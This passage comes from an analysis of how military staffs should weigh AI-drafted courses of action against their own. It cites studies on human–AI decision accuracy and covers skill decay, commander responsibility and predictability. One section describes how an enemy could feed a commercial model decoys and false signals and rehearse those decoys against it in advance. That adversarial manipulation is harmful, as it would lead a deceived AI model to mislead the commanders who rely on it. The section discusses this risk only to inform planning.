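The difference between deciding and creating also matters for staffs, because planning involves both. Officers may improve results by developing a COA with the model but worsen them by overruling it when choosing between COAs. In over 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Most of this research also predates the widespread use of language models at work, so it is better evidence of how people handle advice than of how well current models plan.

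*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Prompting skill may explain part of this gap, since the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own.

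Later results are less discouraging. In the trial with 70 physicians, those who used the model scored about as well as the model alone. In another study, people who saw a language model's explanations of law school logic questions did better than the AI. People can therefore improve on an AI's answers when they can check its reasoning, at least on short problems with a known solution.

Practice may also help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same set of studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received both the AI's explanations and this feedback, the combination tended to beat the better party alone (g = 0.30), although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, the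 combination did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.31). No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

A staff rarely gets this kind of feedback, because it tries one COA, sees a result that also depends on luck and the enemy, and never learns how the other COA would have turned out. Exercises can provide some of it if instructors know which plan contains a planted fault and tell the staff soon after it chooses. Telling officers only who won the exercise would teach them much less about when to overrule the model.

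### Reasons for drafting first beyond accuracy

One reason for the staff to keep drafting plans is to stay in practice. War on the Rocks warns that officers who always plan with a model could forget how to do it by hand, and would then be unable to plan if their connection failed. Deferring to the model would also become more justified, but only because the officers had let their own skill decline. If lack of practice lowers the staff's accuracy from 60% to 40%, the threshold against a model that is right 90% of the time rises from 86% to 93%.

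The same article proposes shrinking headquarters mostly by cutting the people who produce information, while keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. But officers have traditionally gained that experience by producing the information. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* lists the skills planners will need as a subject for future research. However, a staff can practice in exercises, so the need for practice doesn't justify using a worse plan on a real mission.

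The commander's responsibility for a plan is a weaker reason for having people draft their own plan than it first appears. A commander has to understand a plan well enough to change it when the main attack stalls, and sketching an alternative is a good way to learn where the plan is fragile, but wargaming the model's plan might teach the same thing. The commander is also responsible for losses caused by rejecting a better plan.

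Enemy deception is a better reason to be careful about deferring. An enemy can feed the model decoys and false signals. If the model is commercially available, the enemy can also test decoys against it many times in advance, which is much harder to do with a particular staff. A model's accuracy in exercises may overstate its accuracy in war. If deception cut the model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and the staff's accuracy stayed at 60%, the threshold would fall from 86% to 50%. But officers who read the same false reports may be fooled too. Drafting first protects against deception mainly when officers use information the model didn't have, such as a conversation with the reconnaissance unit that saw the supposed tanks.

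An enemy may also predict the model's plan. Suppose an attack has these chances of success:

| | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 40% | 70% |
| Attack in the south | 60% | 30% |

If the enemy is equally likely to guard either place, the north offers a 55% chance of success and the south 45%, so a good model will keep recommending the north. An enemy who expects this will guard the north, and the chance of success there falls to 40%. Officers who always prefer the north would be just as predictable. A commander who tosses a coin to choose between the two has a 50% chance whatever the enemy does. The staff's draft is useful here because it supplies a second workable plan, but a model could supply one too.

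The problems in DASH-3 were unfamiliar, and the best tool still did better than the people, which weakens the common argument for trusting human judgment in novel situations. That tool had clean data, though, and a new kind of crisis may come with incomplete and conflicting reports. MA-Bench suggests that in such a crisis officers should pay most attention to what the situation implies but no document states.

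These arguments give the staff a stronger reason to do some independent work before opening the model's draft than to choose their own plan afterwards. A brigade staff could spend 15 minutes listing tasks, risks and coming decisions, then use the model's plan unless someone finds a specific fault. A commander who lets officers overrule the model more freely than that should have evidence that their changes improve the plan. To get that evidence, instructors could grade the model's unedited drafts and the staff's final plans during exercises, without knowing which is which. If the unedited drafts are consistently better on road timings but worse on the use of the reserve, the commander can keep the model's timings and have the staff decide when to commit the reserve.
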